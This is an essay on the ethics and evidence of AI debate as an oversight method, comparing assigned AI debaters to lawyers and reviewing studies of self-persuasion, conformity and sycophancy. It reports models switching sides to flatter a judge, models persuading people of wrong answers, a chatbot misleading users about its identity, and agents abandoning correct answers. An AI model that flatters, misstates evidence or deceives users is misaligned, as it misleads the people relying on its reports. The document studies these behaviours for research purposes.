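Defenders of the standard conception reply that Luban asks for a justification of individual acts when it is the practice that needs justifying. They often cite John Rawls, who distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. A baseball player can't ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would do more good on this occasion. Similarly, they argue, if we have reason to keep the courts, lawyers should follow the courts' rules even when breaking one would be better. The comparison is less persuasive when the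 rules harm people who never agreed to take part.

Any justification an AI debater gets from its role depends on the value of debate as an institution. Debate doesn't protect anyone's dignity or restrain a government, so its only benefit is that judges reach the right answer more often than they would by other means. If a judge does equally well with a single model that lays out both sides, the role can't justify arguing for what the debater believes is false, however the debaters behave.

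Debate may also work without assigned advocates. Applbaum separates two claims that people often make for adversary systems. The first is that it is better for everyone to be partisan than for everyone to take a broad view. The second is that if some people are partisan, everyone should be, though it might be better still if nobody were. When a consultant defends a wrong answer and nobody contradicts it, there is good reason to add an opponent, but this supports only the second claim. To justify assigning sides in real use, a developer would have to show that assigned advocates help the judge more than an alternative such as a critic that is free to agree. In an experiment, measurement is reason enough to assign sides, and nobody acts on a wrong verdict.

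If the role is necessary, the next question is how firmly it must be performed. Tim Dare's *The Counsel of Rogues?* (2009), which defends the standard conception, distinguishes "mere zeal", pursuing everything the law entitles a client to, from "hyper-zeal", pursuing any advantage the lawyer can extract from the law, whether or not the client is entitled to it. Dare thinks the role requires only mere zeal. Critics can answer that lawyers often disagree about exactly what the client is entitled to.

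For a debater, mere zeal would mean presenting all the support that the evidence gives its answer, and hyper-zeal would mean using whatever persuades the judge, including the judge's known biases. Debaters will disagree about how much support that is, just as lawyers disagree about entitlements. But padding an argument with jargon clearly goes beyond mere zeal, because it doesn't give the judge any evidence. Mere zeal includes commitment and persistence against a judge's first impression, but not a duty to hide or deny evidence, because the judge doesn't need anyone to do that.

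In the debate about *The Cool War*, the duty to present the evidence for B justifies quoting Pashkov's remark about disturbances close to the United States, but not GPT-4's statement that the text had no explicit evidence that the Cubans were merely scapegoats.

A lawyer whose argument helps a guilty man go free can still say that she protected his right to a defense, but a debater whose argument leads the judge to the wrong answer has only one possible defense, which is that arguments of this kind help judges more often than they mislead them. Pashkov's remark could pass this test even though it supports the wrong answer, because a judge who hears it can also hear it explained. The test has to apply to kinds of argument rather than individual arguments, because a debater would have to decide which answer was right before it could drop every argument it expected to mislead.

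### Is an assigned argument a lie?

An actor who says he is the king of Denmark isn't lying, because he and the audience both understand that he isn't presenting the claim as his own belief. His assertion is performative, whereas a sincere assertion presents a claim as something the speaker believes. The thesis of an essay written for a debating exercise is also performative, and so is an AI debater's statement that "the answer is B" when the judge knows that the protocol assigned the sides.

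The judge knows that a coin flip assigned the sides, but that doesn't excuse everything else the debater says. A judge who can't see the story has to rely on the debater for a statement like "The story never mentions an invoice," and knowing how the sides were assigned doesn't make a false statement any less false. "This remark shows that Pashkov wanted to cause trouble" falls between reporting what the text says and arguing for the assigned conclusion. It claims that one thing supports another, and a judge who has the remark can assess that inference whether or not the debater believes it. So the debater may argue insincerely for a conclusion, provided that it is sincere about the evidence.

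Applbaum raises a difficulty for the comparison with actors. He writes that art and play can create false beliefs without bending anyone's will, whereas a lawyer's deception aims at the will. A debater is closer to the lawyer in this respect, because it wants the judge to choose its assigned answer, while an actor doesn't want the audience to act on what he says.

The judge's consent can answer part of this objection. Applbaum argues that expecting to be deceived is different from consenting to it. Voters expect politicians to lie, but that doesn't make the lies acceptable. He also thinks that real adversary professions rarely meet the conditions for genuine consent. A debate can come closer, because the judge can read the rules beforehand and refuse to take part. A judge who agrees to hear the best case for each answer accepts some risk of being persuaded of the wrong one, but does not agree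 to accept false reports about the story. People who later depend on the verdict may not have consented at all.

The same words can also be sincere in one protocol and performative in another. In open debate, one debater chooses its own answer, which gives the judge some reason to think that it believes what it says. The judge therefore needs to know which debater chose its answer and which was assigned one.

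A model that has misread the story and thinks B is right isn't lying when it argues for B, because lying requires believing that what one says is false. A harder case is a model that has no settled view and produces whatever supports B. It doesn't believe its statements are false either, so on the usual definition it isn't lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true "bullshit". For a judge who relies on the debater for facts, this indifference can be as harmful as a lie. The English bar's rule against recklessness would prohibit it, which a ban on lying would not do.

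### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also face this question in ordinary use, since people often ask chatbots for one-sided arguments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior, tells models to fulfill most such requests. Its examples include arguments that cities should limit buildings to three stories and that Stalin was a good leader. In the sample answer about Stalin, the model makes the case but adds that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths.

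A separate rule forbids models from lying, which includes making intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A developer or user can override the rule only with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article. Supplying them isn't a lie, because the user doesn't have "a reasonable expectation of truth". This is close to the distinction between sincere and performative assertion, where the type of assertion depends on what the listener expects.

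OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) repeats that only explicit instructions can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI revised the rules in August, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but no change to the rules on lying or arguing a side.

"Argue for answer B" is an explicit request for a partisan case but not for misreporting the story, so a model that follows these rules should argue for B without denying the arrests. Every one-sided argument leaves something out, and OpenAI doesn't specify how much a model may omit when asked for one, so a debate protocol would need its own disclosure rule. OpenAI also tells models not to change their stance solely to agree with a user, which supports keeping the assigned position when a judge expresses doubt without giving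 a reason.

In one respect, the rules are too permissive for debate. OpenAI describes a developer who runs a chatbot called Fred and doesn't want users to know that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred answers that it isn't sure. OpenAI counts this as correct behavior, although it warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. The model needs the developer's permission but not the user's. In a debate, the person who relies on the verdict should also have to agree to any misstatements. That person may be the developer, who would then be helping to deceive itself by allowing them.

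OpenAI's reason for wanting models to follow instructions resembles Wendel's argument about lawyers. OpenAI writes that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on their benefit to society, it would have to judge moral questions on everyone's behalf. But this reasoning concerns people's freedom to use a model as they wish, and doesn't show that an argument for a false answer will help a judge.

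### Should an honest assistant do this at all?

One might still object to giving this job to a model that people also rely on for honest answers, for example to medical questions. Brennan (2000), in *Method In Legal-Ethical Reasoning*, makes a comparable point about lawyers, drawing on his experience as a criminal defense lawyer in Canada. He writes that each of us is one whole person with many roles, and that lawyers should resolve their dilemmas by common morality and answer publicly for what they do. He cites a 1992 Gallup survey in which only 22 percent of Americans rated lawyers' honesty and ethical standards as high or very high. People may come to see AI models the same way if they know that developers train them to defend whatever answer they are given.

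Postema also worries that a role changes the person who plays it. A lawyer at least chooses her profession and has a life outside it. If a developer trains one model both to win debates and to answer questions honestly, both kinds of training change the same network. We would need experiments to find out whether advocacy then spreads to the model's other behavior.

The best reply is that debate is meant to check an assistant's honesty and judgment, which a person who asks a single assistant has to trust. An assistant that refuses to argue for answers it rejects also makes its own mistakes harder to find. If it has wrongly settled on A, somebody has to argue for B, and a copy of the same model may be the only system able to do so.

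This reply justifies arguing for a conclusion one doesn't believe, but not making false statements about the evidence, which make the assistant's mistakes harder to find. Developers can also reduce the risk by training a separate model for debates, at some extra cost, and by labeling its speeches. The labels have to stay attached when a speech appears outside the debate, because someone who reads Debater B's argument on its own can't tell that its conclusion was assigned by a coin flip.

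## What happens to people who are assigned a side?

Experiments can test Postema's worry that a role changes the person who plays it. Since the early 1970s, psychologists, lawyers and economists have randomly assigned people to sides and measured which evidence they look for, what they tell the judge and what they come to believe. Other researchers have measured what the judge decides.

### Working hardest on a weak case

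In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in an invented criminal case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, meet in a tavern to talk about their gambling. Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The legal question is whether the stabbing was lawful self-defense.

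Each student bought facts about the case with points they believed were worth money, with each fact costing more than the last, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half the students to advance one party's interests and tied part of their pay to the verdict. They told the others to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. Each student also learned whether the attorney on the other side was partisan or neutral. The researchers set the share of purchased facts that favored the student's side at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

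These partisans investigated more thoroughly than neutral attorneys, as defenders of the adversary system say partisans do, but only when most of the facts were against them. When they faced another partisan, they bought an average of 27.5 facts if a quarter were favorable, 19.6 if half were, and 17.0 if three-quarters were. Neutral attorneys bought between 19 and 24 in every condition. The losing advocate in Beniers and colleagues' model stops searching because she can no longer win, but these students could still win and were short of favorable facts.

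The partisans told the judge almost nothing that hurt their clients, so the balance of facts the judge heard depended on who presented them.

| Balance the attorneys found | Two neutral attorneys | One partisan (whose share comes first) and one neutral | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

Two partisan attorneys made a lopsided case look closer because the one with the weak case searched more. That attorney bought 27.5 facts, of which nearly 7 were favorable, while the one with the strong case bought 17, of which nearly 13 were favorable. If each hands over only the favorable facts, the weak side supplies about 35 percent of what the judge hears, close to the 36 percent that Lind and colleagues observed. If both had bought the same number of facts, the judge would still have seen a 25–75 split,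 even though each attorney was hiding everything unfavorable. A judge who knew how many facts each attorney had bought could correct for the distortion.

Lind and colleagues see some value in the distortion, because attorneys may happen to find an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. If the full evidence is evenly balanced but the search turns up a 25–75 split, the shift to 36–64 brings it closer to the truth. But the same shift occurs when 25–75 is accurate. The experiment can't show which situation is more common, because the researchers set the proportions themselves.

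Debate protocols can hide an imbalance in the evidence more completely than these attorneys did. In the experiments with hidden stories, both debaters have the whole text and the same amount of space. If each fills that space with points for its own answer, the judge sees about as much material for one side as for the other, however unequal the evidence in the story is. The judge then has to notice that one side's points are weaker or have become repetitive. If debaters may stop when they run out of evidence, instead of having to use every turn, the judge can infer some of the imbalance from when they stop.

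The two neutral attorneys gave the judge the most accurate picture. However, they were neutral because the researchers told them to be and removed their incentive to be partisan, and developers turn to debate because they can't assume a model will be neutral. Applbaum's weaker claim for adversary systems was that if some people are partisan, everyone should be. The experiment supports this claim only for balanced evidence, where adding a second partisan removed a 10-point error. When the evidence was lopsided, two partisans misstated the balance by 11 points, and a partisan facing a neutral attorney misstated it by 8 or 13 points.

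These figures come from small groups, with only eight students in each of the lopsided conditions. The researchers also assembled the pairs afterwards, because some students' opponents had not actually been present. In *Book Review*, which discusses the 1975 book of Thibaut and Walker's collected experiments, Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would work hardest on their weakest cases, because a busy public defender might settle a hopeless case and spend the time on one she can win. An AI debater has only one case to work on, so it is more like the student than the public defender.

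### Two voices and a prejudiced judge

Fuller and Randall claimed that partisan advocates stop a judge from deciding too early. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making*, using college students as judges and a similar tavern fight as the case. The judges heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the stabbing was lawful and 25 suggesting that it wasn't. Some judges heard one person read all 50, while others heard a "prosecution" and a "defense" each read their own 25. Beforehand, the researchers prejudiced half the judges by reading them a series of similar cases, most of which were unlawful.

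Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* reports that judges without the prejudice reached much the same verdicts under both arrangements, while prejudiced judges found the defendant guilty more often when a single person had read everything. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the statements against him, the stage that worried Fuller and Randall.

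The presenters in this experiment read out the same sentences in both conditions and didn't argue, rebut or persist, so the effect came entirely from dividing the sentences between two people. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what a known partisan says but are less wary of someone who appears balanced. If so, a judge might get part of the benefit of debate from a single model whose two cases appear under separate labels, though unprejudiced judges may not need the separate labels.

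Damaska, a law professor who had studied both legal systems, thought the experiment showed much less than it seemed to. The judges didn't have to find any facts, because the presenters gave them facts that nobody questioned. In an inquisitorial trial the judge questions the witnesses, but here both groups of judges only listened. Since the invented case had no right answer, the prejudiced judges who voted to convict may have been correct. In his view, the experiment showed only that in a close case, two people summing up established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one.

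He proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, list everything a viewer could observe, show the film to witnesses, and have judges reconstruct the event under each procedure. The list would serve as an answer key. Michael and colleagues also had an answer key, in their hidden stories, but they didn't give their judges a prejudice to overcome. Their results therefore show how accurate the judges were but don't directly test Fuller and Randall's claim.

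Later experiments also looked at how judges handle competing accounts. *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* reports that competition between experts helped people make better decisions, contrary to the predictions of standard models in which claims can't be checked and lying carries no penalty. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied cases in which the decisive facts stayed hidden. Shin had argued that an arbitrator should then rule against the party who was more likely to have had proof. Participants did not reason this way, and those judging adversarial proceedings were more inclined to divide the money equally than those judging inquisitorial ones.

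Choosing a midpoint between two positions is particularly harmful when the presentation makes them look more evenly supported than they are. A debate judge usually has to pick an answer, but one who reports a probability can still choose the midpoint by staying near 50 percent. Human judges may therefore need explicit instructions about what a missing quotation implies.

### Coming to believe an assigned side

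People who argue for a position tend to become more convinced of it. The best evidence comes from competitive debating, where organizers assign sides at random and participants are used to it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at two in-person and two online tournaments. Each debate began with a motion, such as that the house regrets the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The debaters learned their side and had 15 minutes to prepare, without research. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely it was that certain factual statements were true and how often their side would win the parallel debates in other rooms. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

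The two groups held the same beliefs before they knew their sides. Fifteen minutes later, debaters on the proposing side thought a statement that helped their side was about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than the other group did. They also rated the proposing side's chance of winning a majority of the other debates 6 points higher. Both effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Debaters' assigned side had no reliable effect on how they divided a donation between two charities before the debate, and a small effect after it.

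Hearing the other side for an hour didn't bring the two groups' views closer together. The gap in factual beliefs fell from 7 points to 5, and the gap in confidence among online debaters rose from about 7 to 8, but neither change was statistically reliable. The debaters had been listening, since they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side afterwards, up from 2.8. At the online tournaments, four-fifths of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

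Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, but both groups were equally overconfident about their side's chances.

Earlier laboratory studies found effects almost five times as large on average. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favored striking results, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people polarize easily. In one of those studies, from 1995, people negotiated over an invented lawsuit after learning which party they represented. When other researchers repeated it exactly, they found effects about half the original size. The field results also varied a great deal between motions, so the result for one motion does little to predict the result for another.

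In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) assigned law students a side at random in a classroom exercise. Within 40 minutes, they made predictions biased in its favor, although lawyers are taught that they can argue for a client and still judge the case objectively. Reminding the students that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy did not help. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype and Should They?* found similar overconfidence at three American law schools in moot court competitions, where students argue an invented appeal for a side they didn't choose.

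These people all built a case, so they might have become convinced because they had thought of more arguments for their own side. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) tested advocacy without arguments in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*. Their ten experiments had 3,104 participants in total. In the first, people read about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for embezzlement, and were told either that he was guilty or that he was innocent. They then became his prosecutor or his defender in a game that required no reasoning. The defender only had to press the space bar whenever the word "GUILTY" appeared under Harrison's photograph, and the prosecutor did the same for "INNOCENT". Pressing it within two seconds removed the word and counted as disproving a piece of evidence. The five people on each side who disproved the most would each win ten dollars.

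Other versions ruled out simpler explanations. In one, the defender had to frighten and shame Harrison to keep him from confessing, while the interrogator had to befriend him, so being on his side no longer meant being kind to him. In another, some people learned the prosecutor's rules but knew they would never play. In a third, people were warned that their role might bias them and that success depended on a fair opinion.

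Across the experiments, having a reason to advocate was enough to shift people's beliefs about Harrison's character, his guilt and the punishment he deserved. The bias persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate, and professional lawyers showed it too. *The Adversarial Bias (2025)*, a review of research on such roles, argues that the roles distort both how people interpret evidence and what they conclude from it.

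Even a sincere lawyer's confidence partly reflects which side hired her, which is another reason for the legal rule against vouching. If an AI debater's confidence shifts in the same way, a statement such as "I am convinced the answer is B" partly reflects which side the debater was randomly assigned, even if it is being honest.

Believing in their assigned side may also help debaters win. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side scored higher. Rewarding wins could therefore favor debaters who have persuaded themselves, which is a problem for a protocol that relies on debaters to know when they are wrong.

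### Experts who work for one side

Expert witnesses are supposed to be impartial. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two standard risk assessment tools. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defense had. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

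This result matters for debate because the experts showed bias even though they had been asked only to report a measurement. In the last section, a debater could argue insincerely for a conclusion as long as it was sincere about the evidence. Murrie and colleagues' experiment suggests that a role can change how people read the evidence even when they don't intend to mislead. But scoring a file takes judgment, so this bias should affect a debater much less when it copies a sentence from a story than when it describes what the sentence implies. *Empirical Test of Adversarial Allegiance (2024)*, a master's thesis, describes the effect in experts as well demonstrated but its mechanism as unclear.

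### The devil's advocate and the real dissenter

Organizations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate because disagreement seems to make groups think more carefully. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared people who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The real dissenters stimulated other people's thinking more than any of the three did.

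Part of the reason may be that real disagreement is itself evidence. If someone who has read the story believes B, they may have seen something in it that supports B, and the judge should consider that. When a coin flip decides who argues for B, the judge loses this evidence and has only the arguments to go on. The judge would learn more from a critic that objected when it was free to agree than from one assigned to object.

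The experiment measured the thinking that dissent provoked in a group. A debate judge hears evidence for two answers and chooses between them, so the experiment doesn't show that assigned debaters lead judges to worse verdicts. A devil's advocate is also more useful when no real dissenter exists, which is often the case with several copies of one model.

### Which of these effects could a language model have?

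Debaters, whether people or models, have reason to report selectively when they are rewarded for winning and not penalized for omissions. AI debaters that have to look for documents should also search harder when their case is weak, as long as the reward makes the effort worthwhile. Neither effect requires the debater to believe anything. Together they make a lopsided case look more even, so replacing people with models would not remove the distortion.

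Self-persuasion is less certain in language models. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of it in human debaters to thinking up more arguments for their own side and not correcting for this. A model could do something similar within one debate, because what it has already written influences what it writes next. After writing five paragraphs in favor of B, it may rate B as more likely than it did at the start. But a new copy that hasn't seen those paragraphs would start from the original view. The tournament debaters' beliefs were still shifted the next day, whereas a model's shift would last only if the developer trained it on the debates or gave it a record of them.

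The bias that Melnikoff and Strohminger found is harder to apply to AI debaters, because it arose from a ten-dollar bonus before anyone had made an argument. A model has no use for money and no loyalty to a paying client. But it has learned from a lot of human writing in which prosecutors sound sure of guilt and defenders sound sure of innocence, so telling it "you are defending answer B" might change its stated beliefs for a different reason.

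How assigned sides affect a judge depends on whether the judge is a person or an AI. A person may give less weight to a debater they know is partisan, settle on a midpoint between the two sides when facts are missing, or take sincere dissent more seriously than assigned dissent. An AI judge might do any of these because people do, but researchers would have to test each model separately to find out.

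Developers can test debaters for self-persuasion more easily than psychologists can test people. They can randomly assign copies of a model to A or B, ask each for its honest probability before and after it argues, and ask the same question of a copy that has no side. Schwardmann and colleagues had to use the tournament's adjudicators as their group without a side, and the adjudicators' average beliefs fell between those of the two sides. Copies of one model can be identical except for the assignment. If the assigned copies do persuade themselves, a developer who wants the model's own opinion should ask the copy that never had a side.

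## Do AI debaters give way to a judge or an opponent?

Language models often change their answers when someone disagrees. It is less clear whether a model will give up an answer it was assigned to defend. Most of the evidence comes from models that were free to change their answers, so it applies more to some debate protocols than others. The most direct evidence on judges is about which side a model picks when it can choose.

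### Picking the judge's side

For their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question five times to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) and treated each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145.

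For each question, the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the model, told the model to convince this judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. A model that put duty ahead of retribution, for example, might be told that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. All four models rarely switched sides when they knew nothing about the judge, but did so much more often with these descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent.

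Siding with the judge was sycophantic, but it was also a sensible way to win. The models may not have changed their opinions, but they used what they knew about the judge. That is a reason to hide the judge's views from any debater that chooses its own side.

The debaters' beliefs about the judge were also false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave the verdicts, was instructed to be objective and was not assigned a personality.

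### Better arguments for the losing side

All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for each side of a question, it tended to prefer the ones that went against that model's belief, and rated them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments were also slightly more aggressive.

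Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which can look like better arguments, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the two evaluators answered different questions. Haiku read a whole debate and decided which side was right, while GPT-5-chat compared single arguments for qualities such as clarity. A debater who argues very clearly for a bad answer can therefore do well in GPT-5-chat's comparison and still lose the debate.

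Haiku's verdicts also depended heavily on the question. For each question, it judged 24 versions of the simultaneous debates, with different debaters and argument orders, and on average it chose the same side 84.5 percent of the time. It probably shared many of the debaters' opinions. One dilemma is whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A model arguing for the bribe is probably arguing against its own belief, but it would probably lose even if it were sincere.

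So debaters may have an advantage when arguing for their beliefs only because they have the easier side. Discarding the questions on which any model wavered could have made this problem worse, because it removed many of the closer cases. A better test would use questions on which two debaters disagree and check whether the one that believes an answer defends it better than the one that doesn't, after adjusting for their general skill.

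Carro and colleagues think their result supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It may, but their questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether sincere debaters lead judges to the truth. The researchers also call their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak.

### Conceding an assigned answer

Once the sides were fixed, Carro and colleagues told every debater that it was "not allowed to concede or abandon" its stance. Their experiment therefore can't show whether debaters give way during a debate.

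Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. People answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a language model that had been told which answer to argue for. When people did not learn the right answers afterwards, a model that had consistently argued for wrong answers still persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for one that had consistently argued for right answers. A model that readily gave up wrong answers would probably have been less persuasive, but this is only indirect evidence about concessions.

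Jones and colleagues also note that some wrong answers were hard to defend coherently. A model may therefore struggle with an assigned answer because of the answer itself, not because someone disagrees with it.

Debaters can also become more confident as they argue. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that when a model debated a copy of itself, the debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 64 percent at the opening to 75 percent at the close, although only one could win. Debaters who were told their chance was 50 percent still raised their average estimate from 50 to 57 percent.

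### Agents that try to agree

The opposite tends to happen in multi-agent debate, where several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and then answer again, often ending with a vote. The models have no assigned sides, and each is supposed to give its own best answer.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied groups of two or three agents built from the open-weight models Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. The agents answered hard exam questions from MMLU-Pro and everyday reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA. The researchers called a disagreement "collapsed" if at least one agent started with the right answer but the group didn't end up agreeing on it. On CommonsenseQA, this happened in 86 percent of such disagreements between two Llama agents and 82 percent of those between two Qwen agents.

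These figures overstate how often agents abandoned a right answer, because they include pairs that were still disagreeing at the end. But agents that abandoned right answers more often also tended to echo the others without reasoning for themselves, according to a model that scored their replies (correlation 0.90).

A judge who had to pick one agent's answer reduced the collapse rate to about 41 percent for both pairs. Part of that drop is automatic, since the judge resolves every disagreement, but accuracy improved too. On MMLU-Pro, a single Qwen agent was right 66.5 percent of the time, two Qwen agents without a judge 66.6 percent, and two with a judge 71.1 percent.

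Yao and colleagues also tried to make the agents more or less compliant. They wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Without these instructions, two Qwen agents got 83.6 percent of CommonsenseQA questions right. With them, accuracy ranged from 82.0 percent, when both agents were peacemakers, to 83.9 percent for the best combination. Qwen paired with Llama got 81.0 percent right without the instructions and between 79.0 and 82.1 percent with them, doing best when both agents were troublemakers.

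Yao and colleagues recommend mixing compliant and stubborn agents, but their evidence for this is thin. The gains over giving agents no instructions are 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points, and some of that may be luck because these are the best results out of 45 and 81 combinations. They have better evidence against pairing two compliant agents.

### Right to wrong, and wrong to right

An agent that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a correct answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, counted both kinds of switch. They formed teams of ten copies of a small open-weight model. Over three rounds, each agent read the other nine agents' reasoning and could revise its answer, and then the team voted. In comparison teams, agents went through the same rounds without seeing each other's work. The teams were tested on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word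 problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult exam questions in subjects such as physics and logic.

| Model and task | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Team accuracy after debate | Team accuracy after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
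| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than revising alone in every row, though the differences for Llama could be chance.

The first two percentages can mislead, because 12.9 percent is a share of right answers and 18.9 percent is a share of wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 Qwen agents have the right answer to an exam question. If 12.9 percent of them drop it, about eight right answers are lost. If 18.9 percent of the other 40 correct themselves, about eight are gained, so the total stays about the same despite the higher correction rate.

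Agents also drop right answers for different reasons. On the exam questions, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5 percent of the time, which looks like conformity. Ministral agents did so only 26.5 percent of the time on the arithmetic problems. They also agreed with each other less after debating than after working alone, so reading nine other solutions seems to have confused them.

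Some agents that change their answers after seeing other agents' answers would have changed them anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five GPT-4o agents questions from MMLU-Pro and looked at those on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, agents changed their own 37 percent of the time. Of the answers they kept, 29 percent changed to another agent's answer once the agent saw what the others had chosen, without their reasons. Of those 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

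Some of the agents that had held out until then switched when they were given reasons. Of these 487 additional switches, 146 corrected an error and 166 introduced one. The researchers also tried to discourage agents from adopting each other's answers, whether or not those answers were right. This prevented corrections as well as errors, and accuracy did not detectably improve. An instruction to stand firm in a debate has the same weakness, since both debaters would receive it.

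### How current models respond to pushback

Recent models hold out well against a user who merely insists. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies between June and September 2026. In each scene, a user sends four messages and keeps pressing whatever the model replies. In one, a user who claims to teach math insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, a parent insists that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere. In other scenes, the user asks for forged documents or for praise of a bad plan.

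Newer models gave way less often. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way to a nursing student who wanted them to be happy that she was dropping out to run an online shop, but seven didn't give way in any other scene. Claude Opus 5.5 gave way in that scene and once over a forged reference, but not about boiling water. Parikh can't tell whether newer models hold out because they are more capable or because of something else that changed with newer releases, so this is only indirect evidence that training has made models firmer.

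A plausible argument is harder for models to resist than insistence. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong answer after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the right answer least often, 17.5 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B most often, 97.3 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 23.4 percent of the time. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so they might do better in ordinary use.

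GPT-5.1's figure rose to 30.4 percent when the researchers told it that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The same claim made all seven models easier to sway, by an average of 7 percentage points. A debater that knows its opponent is a copy of itself may therefore trust the opponent's arguments too much.

Models can also keep an answer for too long. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions about videos while receiving a series of clues. On 14.7 to 29.4 percent of turns, four frontier models repeated an answer that the latest clue had ruled out. A model might resist a false claim about multiplication and also ignore good evidence about a video, so a low rate of giving way doesn't show that it would concede when it should.

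These rates also depend on what researchers count as giving way. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models once on each of their answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 0.8 percent of its claims, and a small DeepSeek model abandoned 40 percent. About a third of all replies contained an apology, but 59 percent of those replies left the original claim unchanged, so a debate judge shouldn't count an apology alone as a concession.

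The wording of the challenge matters too. In tests of small models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that one phrasing made models abandon 0.9 percent of their answers, while three others appeared to raise this to between 25 and 30 percent. However, in at least half of the apparent retreats the model had not abandoned its answer. For example, it might have replied that it had no friends when told that its friends disagreed.

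### What changes when the sides are assigned

Models have different tasks in the group experiments than in judged debate. Yao and colleagues told their agents to use the other agents' solutions as "additional advice" and answer the question again, so an agent that adopted a better answer was following its instructions. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to win and never concede, so a debater that adopted its opponent's answer would have broken them, even if the opponent was right.

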